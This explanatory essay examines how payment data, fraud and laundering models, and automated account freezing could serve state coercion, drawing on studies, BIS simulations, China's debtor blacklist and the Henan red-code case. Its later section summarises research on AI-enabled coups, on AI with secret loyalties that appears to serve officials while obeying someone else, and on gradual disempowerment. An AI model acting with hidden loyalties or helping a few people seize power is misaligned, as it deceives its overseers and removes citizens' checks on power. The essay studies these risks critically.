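An official who doesn't know whom he is looking for has to search for a type of person, so a model must infer people's traits from their purchases. Researchers often score such models by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the trait above a random person who doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

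In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) used the purchases of 4,248 American Amazon customers who had also answered a survey about themselves. They trained a simple model on 80% of the customers and used it to make predictions about the rest. Mitsuhashi and colleagues took a slightly different sample of the same data and gave the purchase histories to a language model that had not been trained on the survey answers.

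| Trait | Model trained on survey answers (Berke and colleagues) | Language model without that training (Mitsuhashi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 | – |
| Aged 55 or older | 0.87 | – |
| Black | 0.81 | – |
| Recently had a child | – | 0.79 |
| Cigarettes in the household | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes in the household | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Lost a job | – | 0.50 |
| Divorced | – | 0.49 |

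The two columns are not strictly comparable, partly because the second study counted people who had recently quit smoking as smokers. Still, the gap on cigarettes suggests that a model does much better when it can learn from known cases. Sharing an account also makes it much harder to infer things about any one person. When Berke and colleagues looked only at people who lived alone and shared their account with nobody, the score for diabetes rose from 0.61 to 0.82.

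The data in both studies included the name of every product bought, which card records lack. Buying rolling papers is a strong clue to marijuana use, but a payment to the shop that sold them is a much weaker one.

Political views would be more useful to a government looking for opponents. *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data* (2023) analysed payments that users of Venmo, an American payment app, had posted publicly. It predicted gender accurately and political affiliation less well. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) questions the common belief that AI can infer any sensitive fact from any ordinary data, and the table gives some support to that criticism. New parents buy nappies, but no comparable product identifies people who have just divorced.

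Despite these limits, a major Japanese bank already uses such a system to profile tens of millions of customers for marketing. The language model interprets about 50,000 common payment patterns rather than each customer's history, and the system attaches each interpretation to every customer who fits the pattern. Staff can type in a description and get a list of matching customers. The designers left out sexual orientation on ethical grounds, but another operator could add it, or add a label for people who seem to support the opposition. Mitsuhashi and colleagues tested accuracy only on the Amazon data, so the error rate of the bank's own labels is unknown.

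### Models trained on billions of payments

Banks and card networks have also begun to build foundation models, which learn from very large amounts of general data before engineers adapt them to particular tasks. A payment model can learn by predicting the next payment, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. *CADENCE* (2026) lists examples from Visa, Revolut, the Brazilian digital bank Nubank and the fraud-detection firm Featurespace.

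*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained for Visa on about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The model correctly predicted the exact shop where a cardholder would pay next 14% of the time, and the type of business 43% of the time. That is impressive in a network of more than 150 million merchants, but the model was wrong about the shop far too often for anyone to sensibly use its predictions to block payments in advance.

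The models are better at detecting payments that don't fit a person's habits. On Visa's own measures of this, TREASURE beat the system then in use by 111%, and *TransactionGPT* beat a production model by 22%. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the financial app Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including taps in the app. The model caught 65% more fraud than Revolut's earlier one, and a larger share of its alerts were correct.

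Visa and Revolut withhold the absolute error rates behind these comparisons because they consider them sensitive, so outsiders can't work out how many innocent customers these models flag. If the earlier model caught one fraud in ten, a model that caught 65% more would still miss more than eight in ten.

PRAGMA scored 47% below Revolut's existing system at detecting money laundering. Ostroukhov and colleagues explain that it reads each customer's history separately, while laundering shows up in the links between accounts. Newer models include those links. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payment company Ant International, describes one that combines payment histories with connections between users. When adapted to a new line of business, it performed 34.5% better than the same design trained from scratch.

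This matters for coercion because a protest movement is also a network of people, some of whom send each other money. Adapting PRAGMA to a new task takes between 12 hours and a few days and adds only 2 to 4% to its parameters. A government with a similar model and a list of known dissidents could presumably adapt the model to look for more people like them, though no published test shows how well that would work.

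### From rule to alert to report

Money laundering is the best-documented case of searching payments for wrongdoers. A bank's monitoring typically goes through four steps:

1. Software compares payments with fixed rules. A rule might look for large cash deposits, or for money that leaves an account soon after it arrives.
2. A payment that breaks a rule sets off an alert.
3. An analyst looks into the customer's history and may ask the customer to explain.
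4. If the analyst still finds the activity suspicious, the bank may report it to the national financial intelligence unit.

Most financial crime alerts are false. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* cites reports that the share is as high as 95% at many banks. In a test described in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), fixed rules caught 78% of the suspicious cases, but only 18% of the cases they flagged were suspicious. A language model working from the alert alone caught 60%, and 31% of its flags were right. The rules scored 0.29 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a system both finds most cases and raises few false alarms. The model alone scored 0.41, which rose to 0.62 when the researchers had it retrieve evidence and added checks on its explanations.

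*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system in live use that looks for money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A language model writes a short case note for each alert. In one month with three analysts, the share of alerts they judged correct rose from 61% to 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. That is about 269 correct alerts instead of 129, and 33 false ones instead of 82. However, the analysts read notes that set out the case against the customer, which may have made them more likely to agree.

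AI agents, which choose their own next steps, are doing more of the analyst's work. The agent in *AMLBench* (2026) starts from a few clues, queries a blockchain, and uses each answer to decide which transfers to follow next. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an agent that searches the web for bad news about a person and uses the results to give that person a risk score. In a country where state media call the government's critics extremists, such an agent could give a critic a high score even if nobody told it to look for critics.

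### Aurora and Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub has run two experiments on whether it helps to look across many banks at once. Both used invented payments designed to resemble real ones.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated 155,250 people and companies with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The best arrangement pooled disguised data from every country and found about 75% of the launderers. It found up to three times as many as fixed rules did when each bank looked only at its own customers, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. The BIS Innovation Hub concluded that real-world trials were essential and has announced a second phase.

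The second, Project Hertha, run jointly with the Bank of England, simulated a year of 308 million payments between 1.8 million accounts, about 1% of which were illicit. The operator of the payment system could see only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each party, while the banks knew far more about their own customers. When each model flagged 1% of accounts, the banks found 44% of the illicit ones, the operator 39%, and the two together 49%. Since the models flagged about as many accounts as were illicit, roughly half the flags were wrong even when the two worked together.

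Hertha is the fairer test of what a central view adds, because it gave the banks and the payment system equally good AI. Aurora compared pooled AI with old-fashioned rules in separate banks, so part of its larger gain came from replacing the rules. For coercion, the 39% may be the more worrying number, because it shows that an operator with no names and very little data did almost as well as the banks.

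Flagging more people finds more offenders but also produces more mistakes. When the payment system in Hertha flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flags were wrong. The models also needed past cases to learn from. Without them, a model that looked only for unusual behaviour found 6% of the illicit accounts, and more than 90% of its flags were wrong.

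### Why most flagged people would be innocent

The people a government wants to coerce may be much rarer than Hertha's launderers. Suppose 50 million people make payments and 50,000 of them, or 0.1%, are targets. A model detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That accuracy would be very good for a task like this.

```
targets flagged:       50,000 × 0.90     =  45,000
other people flagged:  49,950,000 × 0.01 = 499,500
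share who are targets: 45,000 ÷ 544,500  ≈ 8%
```

About 92% of the people the model flags are innocent, although it wrongly flags only 1% of innocent people. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and reports on money laundering often call the first the "false positive rate". For half of its flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of innocent people, or about one in 1,100.

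Human review could remove many of the errors without a large staff. The three analysts in the money mule trial each handled about 100 alerts in a month. At that pace, about 450 analysts could review all 544,500 alerts in a year. But any of them might refuse to cooperate, which gives a government a reason to skip the review.

### Why an inaccurate system can still deter

A court that punished people on this evidence would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A government that wants obedience may not care about these errors, because someone deciding whether to join a banned march cares about how much more likely she is to be punished if she goes.

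Suppose the government automatically freezes the account of everyone the model flags. If she marches, she has a 90% chance of losing her account, and if she stays at home, she has a 1% chance. Let L be what a freeze would cost her and B what marching is worth to her. She gains by marching only if

B > (0.90 − 0.01) × L = 0.89 L

If a freeze would cost her 1,000, the march has to be worth more than 890 to her. That threshold doesn't depend on the number of targets in the population, so the threat is just as strong when targets are rare and most flags are therefore wrong.

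The gap between the two risks can shrink, though. If marchers pay in cash and the model finds only 20% of them, the gap falls from 89 percentage points to 19, and a freeze would have to hurt almost five times as much to deter the same person. Repeated screening also narrows the gap. If the model screened everyone monthly and its errors were independent, it would flag 11% of obedient people within a year and 45% within five years. People who expect to be punished anyway have little reason to obey. In practice, the model would probably keep flagging the same obedient people with unusual habits, and they would have the least reason to go on obeying.

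Deterrence also requires people to know what the government is punishing and to be able to avoid it. If the model flags someone for her religion or relatives, she can't avoid punishment by behaving differently. And half a million wrongly frozen accounts would give many families a new grievance.

### What it would cost to read every payment

Mitsuhashi and colleagues, citing OpenAI's price list in September 2026, put the price of an inexpensive model at a few dollars per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A rough estimate for the same country of 50 million people rests on three assumptions:

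- Each person makes 171 payments a year, the average per account in Hertha, which gives about 8.6 billion payments.
- Each payment takes 100 tokens, enough for the record and a very short verdict.
- Every token costs $3 per million, which is probably too high because models usually charge less for text they read than for text they write.

| How the model reads | Cost per year | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
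| Each payment once, on its own | $2.6 million | 5 cents |
| Each payment together with the person's previous year of payments | $440 million | $9 |

If people made twice as many payments, the first cost would double and the second would quadruple. Even so, both are small for a state. For comparison, Australia's cashless debit card cost about A$2,200 per participant in a year. The wages of the 450 analysts would exceed the cost of the cheaper reading.

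The Japanese researchers estimate that interpreting common patterns costs about a 300th as much as having a model read each customer's history. The bank runs an openly available model on its own computers. A government could do the same, and an AI company that objected could not stop it. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the data and acting on the results, but the cost of reading every payment no longer protects people from having it done.

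### What the records miss and how people adapt

Payment records don't show cash purchases, who was holding the card or why they paid. Someone who bought a train ticket to the capital on the day of a march may be a marcher, a nurse on her way to work or a man visiting his mother. A model can only guess which is most likely, based on the person's other payments.

People also change what they do once they know what the software looks for. Money launderers split large sums into deposits just below the reporting threshold, a practice called smurfing. New methods are harder to catch. In Hertha, the banks' models found 52% of the accounts involved in the kinds of scheme they were trained on, but only 33% of those involved in new kinds. A government's critics could adapt in simpler ways, by paying in cash or asking a friend to buy a ticket for them.

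People with nothing to hide may also use digital payments less. The World Bank's *From data to inference* warns that weak rules on what central banks infer from payments can deter people from using digital payments at all. It gives the example of Brazil's central bank, which can see every transaction on Pix, the country's instant payment system. The World Bank adds that mistaken flags may do the most harm to the people least able to understand or challenge them.

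When people change their behavior to avoid detection, payment records become less informative, but the government can still get what it wants. Suppose 1,000 critics used to buy train tickets by card before every march, and all of them stopped after the government first froze some accounts. Some now pay in cash and still march, while others stay home. An official can't tell from the payment records who has stopped marching, but each person who has stopped still serves the government's aim of reducing protest.

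## What China's social credit system shows

Under China's social credit system, officials and courts keep lists of companies and people who have broken particular rules, share them with other agencies, and deny certain things to those listed. People who warn about payment controls often cite the system as proof that a government already scores its citizens by computer and cuts off those who score badly, but it relies on these lists instead. One of them, the courts' blacklist of debtors, does stop millions of people from making some purchases.

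### Company files, court lists and local points

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its plan for the system in 2014. The Berlin think tank MERICS concluded in *China's Social Credit System in 2021* that the system's main purpose had become to enforce existing laws and regulations. Much of the system concerns companies. If a factory breaks pollution rules, for example, the penalty goes into a file that other agencies can consult before giving the factory a contract or a licence.

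Companies do get scores. *Comprehensive Score* (Zumholz, 2025) describes a national standard, in force since June 2025, for regional ratings that combine a company's penalties, blacklist entries, and tax and environmental grades. In March 2026 the State Council's General Office released a further plan for evaluating companies, which the law professor Larry Catá Backer translated in *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026).

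China has no national social credit score for citizens. Some of the confusion about this comes from Sesame Credit, a private score that Alibaba's financial affiliate launched in 2015. Vincent Brussee calls the popular image of social credit "more bogeyman than reality" in *China's social credit score* and thinks people should worry about more invasive kinds of surveillance. Jeremy Daum also argues in *Untrustworthy* that most people misunderstand social credit, but he warns that China has no independent courts or free media to slow down a government that wants to experiment with new technology.

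Some towns have scored their residents. In Rongcheng, on the east coast, people started with 1,000 points, and in 2018 they lost five for a traffic ticket. *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a study of the scheme in a city of one million people, which it calls Meritown. A 2019 local regulation set out the scoring there.

These schemes never grew into one system. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* attributes this to the number of agencies involved, each with its own interests, and the lack of common data standards. It also describes a severe backlash from Chinese lawyers. In March 2025 the central leadership issued Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System, which let local governments evaluate individuals, but only as a reference for giving rewards. The Opinions also forbid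 including private information or anything unrelated to credit.

The state planning agency (NDRC) and the central bank (People's Bank of China) had published two national lists a week earlier. *关于印发《全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）》和《全国失信惩戒措施基础清单（2025年版）》的通知* (2025) names 13 kinds of information that public bodies may put in credit records and 14 kinds of penalty, including limits on spending, leaving the country and schooling. The lists are valid for two years, and public bodies may go beyond them only if a law, a regulation or a policy document from the central leadership allows it. This restricts local officials far more than the central leadership, which can authorize exceptions itself. A national social credit law was still "not yet enacted" in January 2026, according to the legislation tracker NPC Observer.

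### How a debtor gets on and off the court blacklist

The Supreme People's Court started the blacklist in 2013 to deal with people who lose a lawsuit and then don't pay, such as someone who ignores a judgment over an unpaid loan.

1. The lender asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court orders the man to pay and to declare what he owns. It can also forbid him luxury spending at this stage, before it blacklists him.
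2. The court can put him on the blacklist if he is able to pay but refuses, hides or lies about his assets, or breaks the spending ban.
3. The court publishes his name and part of his identity card number online. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, explains that the court uses public exposure to put pressure on debtors.
4. Airlines and railway companies check buyers' identity cards and passports and refuse to sell him a ticket.
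5. If he pays, the court must take him off the list within three working days. It can also remove him at the lender's written request, if it reviews the request and agrees. If he thinks the listing is a mistake, he can ask the court to correct it and then apply to a higher court, but he stays on the list in the meantime.

The ban covers flights, high-speed trains, expensive hotels, golf courses, nightclubs, property, holidays and high-fee private schools for the debtor's children. The debtor can still buy food, pay rent and take a slow train, and can ask the court for an exception. The Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026 mentions a debtor who got an exception by claiming to need medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble and was prosecuted.

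China Daily's *Courts keeping tabs on those who remain in debt* reported in 2019 that the court had agreements with 60 government bodies to penalise debtors jointly. But the ticket ban doesn't depend on the payment system. The seller refuses the buyer because of who he is, so offering cash or a friend's card makes no difference. A rule like this can be enforced without programmable money if sellers check buyers' identities against a list.

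Where sellers don't check, the ban is much weaker. Cao describes a debtor surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, who visited upscale massage parlours and gave large sums to video game streamers. The court had frozen his bank account, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan ($1,400) each. He even bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and took 25 trips abroad before a court convicted him.

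### How many people are listed, and do they pay?

The court's early totals appear in China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) and Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). The investment platform Webull and GMT8 Press's *Supreme Court* (2025) reposted later court figures.

| Period | Added to the list | Removed through "credit repair" | Purchases blocked |
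|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 to June 2018 | 10.59 million people and companies | – | 11.22 million flights, 4.27 million rail trips |
| October 2013 to July 2019 | More than 14.5 million | – | About 27.3 million plane tickets, nearly 6 million train tickets |
| 2024 | 2.457 million | 2.821 million | – |
| January to June 2025 | 1.033 million | About 1.116 million | – |

The first two rows count everyone the courts had ever listed, including people since removed. The number on the list at one time is smaller, and the *Financial Times* put it at 8.54 million in December 2023. The list shrank for the first time in 2024, by about 364,000 on the figures above, and by another 5.2% in 2025, according to Zhu and Finder (2026), in *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report*. That leaves a little under 8 million people, or roughly 0.7% of Chinese adults. This is dozens of times the share of Russians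 on the list of "terrorists and extremists", though China's restrictions are much milder.

Part of the fall reflects a policy change. The court now tells judges not to list debtors who have nothing to pay with, and to give a grace period to those who are willing and may be able to pay. That makes sense, because a travel ban can't get money out of someone who has none and may make it harder for him to earn any.

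The evidence that blacklisting makes people pay is weak. By mid-2018, 2.46 million listed people had complied with their court orders, about 23% of the 10.59 million entries. These cases can't all be attributed to the blacklist, because courts also freeze accounts and seize property, and some debtors would have paid anyway. Removals from the list aren't conclusive either, since a debtor can come off it without having paid in full. Most of those listed in the first five years seem to have put up with the restrictions or had no money.

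Courts rarely go beyond blacklisting. In 2025 they convicted 4,461 people of refusing to obey judgments, fewer than one for every 1,700 people on the blacklist.

### Political uses

The clearest political rules were in local point schemes. Suining, a county in Jiangsu, began scoring residents in 2010 and deducted points for petitioning the authorities in ways it considered unlawful. Chinese state media compared the scheme to the "good citizen" certificates that Japanese occupiers issued during the war. SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* says behaviour that harms credit records often includes protesting and spreading unapproved information online.

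The court blacklist has no category for dissidents, but it can still be used against them if a court will rule against them. Liu Hu, a journalist who had reported on official corruption, lost a defamation case and ended up on the list. In 2017 he found that he could not buy a plane ticket. He was listed for failing to comply with a judgment, like millions of others, so an airline clerk could not tell his case from theirs.

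The 2025 catalogue also contains lists with more obvious political potential, such as one for people who seriously fail in their national defence duties and one for serious misconduct online. The internet regulator, the police and the press authorities are among those responsible for the online list, and how political it becomes depends on what they count as misconduct. However, most people on the court blacklist appear to be there over money, and there is no good evidence that critics of the government make up more than a tiny share.

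### What people in China think of it

*China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka, 2019) found surprisingly high approval of social credit systems in every group surveyed, with the strongest approval among wealthier, better educated and urban people. *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit*, by Chuncheng Liu, used a 2020 survey of 1,173 urban adults and also found broad support, but Communist Party members were slightly more opposed than others to the harshest measures. Liu suggests this may be because they are under closer surveillance themselves.

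Some respondents may have hidden their doubts, as people in an authoritarian state have reason to, and others may not have known what they were approving. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) tested the second possibility in an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Telling students that the state could use the system for repression reduced their support by 12%, but telling them that it helps to keep social order did not increase it.

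This is probably because the students had already heard the second message. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports that only about 18 of 650 state media reports (2.8%) portrayed the system negatively. In its surveys, people who had learned about the system from state media supported it more. The experiment covered only students and did not measure whether they would have acted on their objections.

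The result is a problem for a government that wants to use such lists against its critics, because the publicity that deters other critics also lowers public support. A government could try to limit the news to the people it wants to frighten, but this is difficult when they can share it by phone.

### The red codes in Henan

A 2022 case involving the health code, a pandemic control separate from social credit, shows how this can go wrong for officials. Everyone had a green, yellow or red code on their phone, depending on their risk of infection. Someone with a red code could not take a train or enter most shops and offices, and might have to go into quarantine.

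In April 2022, several small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors from all over China planned to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June, many of them had their health codes turn red when they arrived and scanned a local QR code, although they had not been near an outbreak. Some who scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou QR code at home got a red code too. Relatives who had travelled with depositors but had no money in the banks kept green codes.

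The depositors compared their experiences online, and even commentators close to the government objected. On 22 June the city's Communist Party disciplinary body announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 871 had not been in Zhengzhou. It blamed Feng Xianbin, who ran the social control section of the city's pandemic headquarters, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, for deciding this without authority. Feng lost his party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and three others received demerits. None is known to have faced criminal charges.

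The red codes kept some people away in June, but they didn't end the protests. On 10 July a large crowd of depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying customers with smaller balances.

A few officials had used a disease-control system against protesters without having to build anything new or persuade the people who enforced it. A station guard who turned away a depositor saw only a red code and had good reason to think he was preventing infections. If Feng had ordered the same guard to stop people from asking for their savings, the guard might have hesitated. The scheme failed because the pattern was so obvious. If the officials had targeted only a few dozen people, or had also given red codes to some unrelated people as cover, the scheme might have taken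 much longer to discover.

### Is the e-CNY tied to social credit?

China has no national citizen score, so its digital currency can't be linked to social credit in the way critics often say, with a low score cutting off a person's access to their money. Versions of this claim circulate online without citing any Chinese rule.

The official documents don't support a looser version of the claim either. The 2025 catalogue of credit information has 13 categories, from court rulings to professional qualifications, and none covers a person's purchases or e-CNY payments. This is fairly good evidence because the People's Bank of China, which runs the e-CNY, helped write the catalogue. The bank also said in a July 2021 white paper that it kept e-CNY data behind a "firewall" and would not give the data to other government agencies unless laws or regulations required it.

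That exception is wide. According to Cao, the central bank is also one of more than ten agencies that help courts find debtors and their assets. A court that can freeze a debtor's bank account could presumably freeze his e-CNY wallet too, but that would be ordinary debt collection, which would apply to any kind of money. Connecting the blacklist to the e-CNY would probably be easy, because both already identify people by name, but there is no public evidence that China has done it.

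The blacklist shows that a state can block particular purchases by millions of people for years, using little more than shared lists and identity checks. It doesn't show that an AI score governs what people buy, and its rules don't restrict everyday spending. Extending the ban from flights to groceries would require both a new rule and a way to identify shoppers, because supermarkets don't ask customers who they are. A payment from a real-name account would identify them, whether they used WeChat Pay, an ordinary bank card or the e-CNY.

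## How automated enforcement could concentrate power

China's debtor blacklist cannot work without enforcers such as the judges who add names to it and the airline clerks who turn listed people away. Mass coercion through payments requires orders that don't depend on enforcers, who might refuse to carry them out. AI could make this possible by doing the enforcers' jobs. The fear is that this would concentrate power, letting a few people decide for the many for a long time without needing their consent or cooperation.

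### Why rulers need other people

In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on the claim that a ruler has only the power that others give him by obeying. A ruler can't guard every prison, collect every tax and run every railway himself, so if enough officials, soldiers and workers stop cooperating, his orders have no effect.

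Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) separates two problems that every dictator has: controlling the population and keeping the loyalty of the allies who help him do it. The allies are usually the greater danger. Svolik found that about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell to coups by insiders, and only about a tenth to popular uprisings.

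The argument about AI starts from this dependence:

1. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders.
2. Those people can refuse an order, delay it or leak it.
3. AI can do their work without refusing, delaying or leaking.
4. A smaller group can therefore rule, and can give orders that human enforcers would have resisted.

Svolik's figures suggest a gap between the third step and the fourth. A ruler who replaces his clerks still has generals and ministers, who are the people most likely to overthrow him. Control of payments would not protect him from them. To be safe, he would have to automate force as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator who does this by building an army and police force of drones and robots that follow his orders and put down uprisings.

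### AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies the argument to seizures of power. It argues that heads of state, generals or the leaders of AI companies could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to one person. AI could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or a ministry while following somebody else's orders. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. These scenarios all require AI much more capable than any that existed when the paper was written in April 2025, though AI has improved a great deal since.

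Some of the scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe involve no fighting. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power from inside the government. They point out that governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a leader could enforce every minor rule against his opponents while ignoring the same offences by his supporters. In one scenario, a popular president puts AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it prioritize his instructions, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. Some officials resign in protest, but the AI takes over their work.

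In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry, but in their account nobody has to plot to take power. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. They expect governments to adopt AI because it is cheaper, because rival states are doing so, and because AI officials would not build up power of their own or object on principle. Crime might fall and public services might improve while citizens slowly lost the means to make the state respond to them.

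In the worst cases Kulveit and colleagues describe, no human really governs the AI-run state, and politicians understand it as little as everyone else does. This would be a different kind of disaster from rule by a dictator or a small group, though the early stages could look much the same.

Davidson and colleagues never mention payments. Kulveit and colleagues come closest in an appendix, which says that people can create new kinds of money but governments can step in and regulate them. Applying either argument to payment systems is therefore an inference. It is easy to make in one respect, because freezing an account is much simpler to automate than a soldier's job. But bank clerks are also a weaker check on power than soldiers, since a few battalions can stop a coup by refusing an order and bank clerks could not, however many refused.

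### Two hundred people or five

A simple calculation shows why the number of enforcers might matter. Suppose an order needs the work of *n* people, and each complies with probability *p*, whatever the others do. The chance that all comply is *pⁿ*. If each person is 99% likely to comply, an order that needs 200 people is carried out only 13% of the time, while one that needs five is carried out 95% of the time.

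Multiplying together each person's chance of complying with an order makes large organisations look far more rebellious than they are, partly because it treats refusals as independent. People in the same office talk to one another, have the same boss and read the same news. In the extreme case, everyone obeys the same 99 orders out of 100 and refuses the other one. Each person is still 99% likely to comply, but an order goes through 99% of the time whether it needs 200 people or five.

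The calculation also leaves out replacements. If a manager can pass a refuser's work to one other person who is just as likely to comply, the task fails only if both refuse, which happens one time in 10,000.

| Assumption | Order needing 200 people | Order needing 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 99% likely to comply, independently | 13% | 95% |
| The same, but everyone decides together | 99% | 99% |
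| Each is 99% likely to comply and has one replacement | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| Each is 90% likely to comply and has one replacement | 13% | 95% |

The last row matters most for a ruler who wants to do something terrible. The ruler can easily replace a few people who refuse, but when one person in ten refuses an order, a large organisation is no better off than it was without replacements.

An order against many people can largely succeed without full compliance. If 200 banks each receive an order to freeze the accounts of a banned party's members and two refuse, the other 198 still carry it out. The refusals help only the members who bank with those two or can move their accounts there.

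Leaks are different, because a single leak can expose the secret and replacing the person responsible can't undo it. The 450 analysts who could check half a million suspicious accounts in a year would all know whom the government was looking for. If each independently had a 99% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that none of them would leak is about 1%. Automation may therefore do more to keep an abuse of power secret than to get the order carried out.

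In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor. The refusals did not stop the order, but the public could see from them that something was badly wrong, and Nixon resigned the following August. If software had carried out the order automatically, the public would not have had that warning.

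### Whether enforcers restrain anyone

The cases in Canada, Russia and Nigeria showed that banks almost never refuse to freeze accounts, so replacing their staff with software might remove little protection.

Those orders were against small groups, however, and the record leaves out orders that nobody gave. A minister who expects banks to refuse to freeze a million accounts won't ask them to. This deterrent effect is plausible but hard to test, because most governments have never frozen a million accounts, and most of those have probably never wanted to.

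Including a person in a system does not necessarily restrain it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments, police forces or armies, including Lavender, which the Israeli military used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The military said that its analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria. According to investigative reports cited in the paper, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only whether the target was male. A bank employee who has to approve hundreds of freezes a day would probably not check them much more carefully.

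### The people automation still needs

A payment system that blocks people automatically still needs engineers to keep it running, administrators to control who can change the list of blocked people, and usually a company to supply the software. It depends on far fewer people than a system run by bank clerks, but each has more power to disrupt it. A clerk who refuses an order delays the freezing of a few accounts, whereas five engineers who walk out together might stop the whole system, and the government could not train replacements in a week.

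How much the need for engineers restrains a ruler depends on what the engineers know. Banks already need software that freezes accounts, because they have to stop fraud and comply with sanctions. The people who maintain it don't have to know that a list of accounts to freeze contains protesters instead of thieves. Similarly, the guards in Henan who turned away depositors with red health codes didn't have to know why the codes were red. Only the people who write the list have to be willing helpers, and the ruler can choose them himself.

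AI might eventually do the engineers' work as well, but then the ruler would have to trust the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that he couldn't, because even the harshest state cannot use threats or prison to make an AI agent obey, as it can with a person. An agent that acts on its own might also break the ruler's laws or work against him. Davidson and colleagues describe a similar danger of secret loyalties, in which AI that seems loyal to the president may really obey the company that trained it.

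This is a good objection to letting AI agents choose whom to punish, but a much weaker one to automatic blocking, because a program that compares an account number with a list exercises no judgement and has no loyalties. Governments have had such software for decades, so for payments the third step of the argument doesn't require more capable AI. AI adds the ability to decide who goes on the list without hundreds of analysts.

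### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

The best evidence on automation and repression comes from China, and none of it concerns payments. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) argues that a dictator can't tell committed opponents from people who are only mildly unhappy, because people hide their opinions from him. He therefore has to spend heavily on public services to keep everyone fairly content. If surveillance lets him identify the committed opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

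Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police system whose first phase combined population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. Police in about 40 prefectures (units between a province and a county) had finished that phase by 2005, and police in about 280 finished later. Xu compared how spending changed between 1994 and 2007 in counties in the early and late prefectures, which controls for fixed differences between the two groups. For the second phase, he used a list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 and the dates when about 660 counties received new street cameras, in three waves ending in 2012.

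Where the system arrived, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose, and so did arrests of activists. Spending on welfare, agriculture and other public services fell. Arrests were few, averaging about 1.5 per county over 12 years in counties of around half a million people, although one county had 256. The low average fits Xu's idea of repression aimed at particular people. The list of arrests comes from human rights groups and must be incomplete. Police who install a new system early may also be more active in other ways, but Xu got similar results after accounting for each county's earlier repression.

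An official in Sichuan told Xu that when someone on a list of known petitioners books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the Golden Shield alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey. If the system could refuse payment for the ticket, the police would not have to send anyone.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined almost three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. It found that police bought more face-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

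It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. They found that weather favorable to protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI than in places where they had bought less. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to richer or more modern cities buying more technology.

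Only about a quarter of the episodes were actual protests, and the rest were demands or threats, such as calls for a boycott. Beraja and colleagues also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. But police contracts did help the firms that won them. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a firm was producing 48.6% more software, including software for ordinary businesses.

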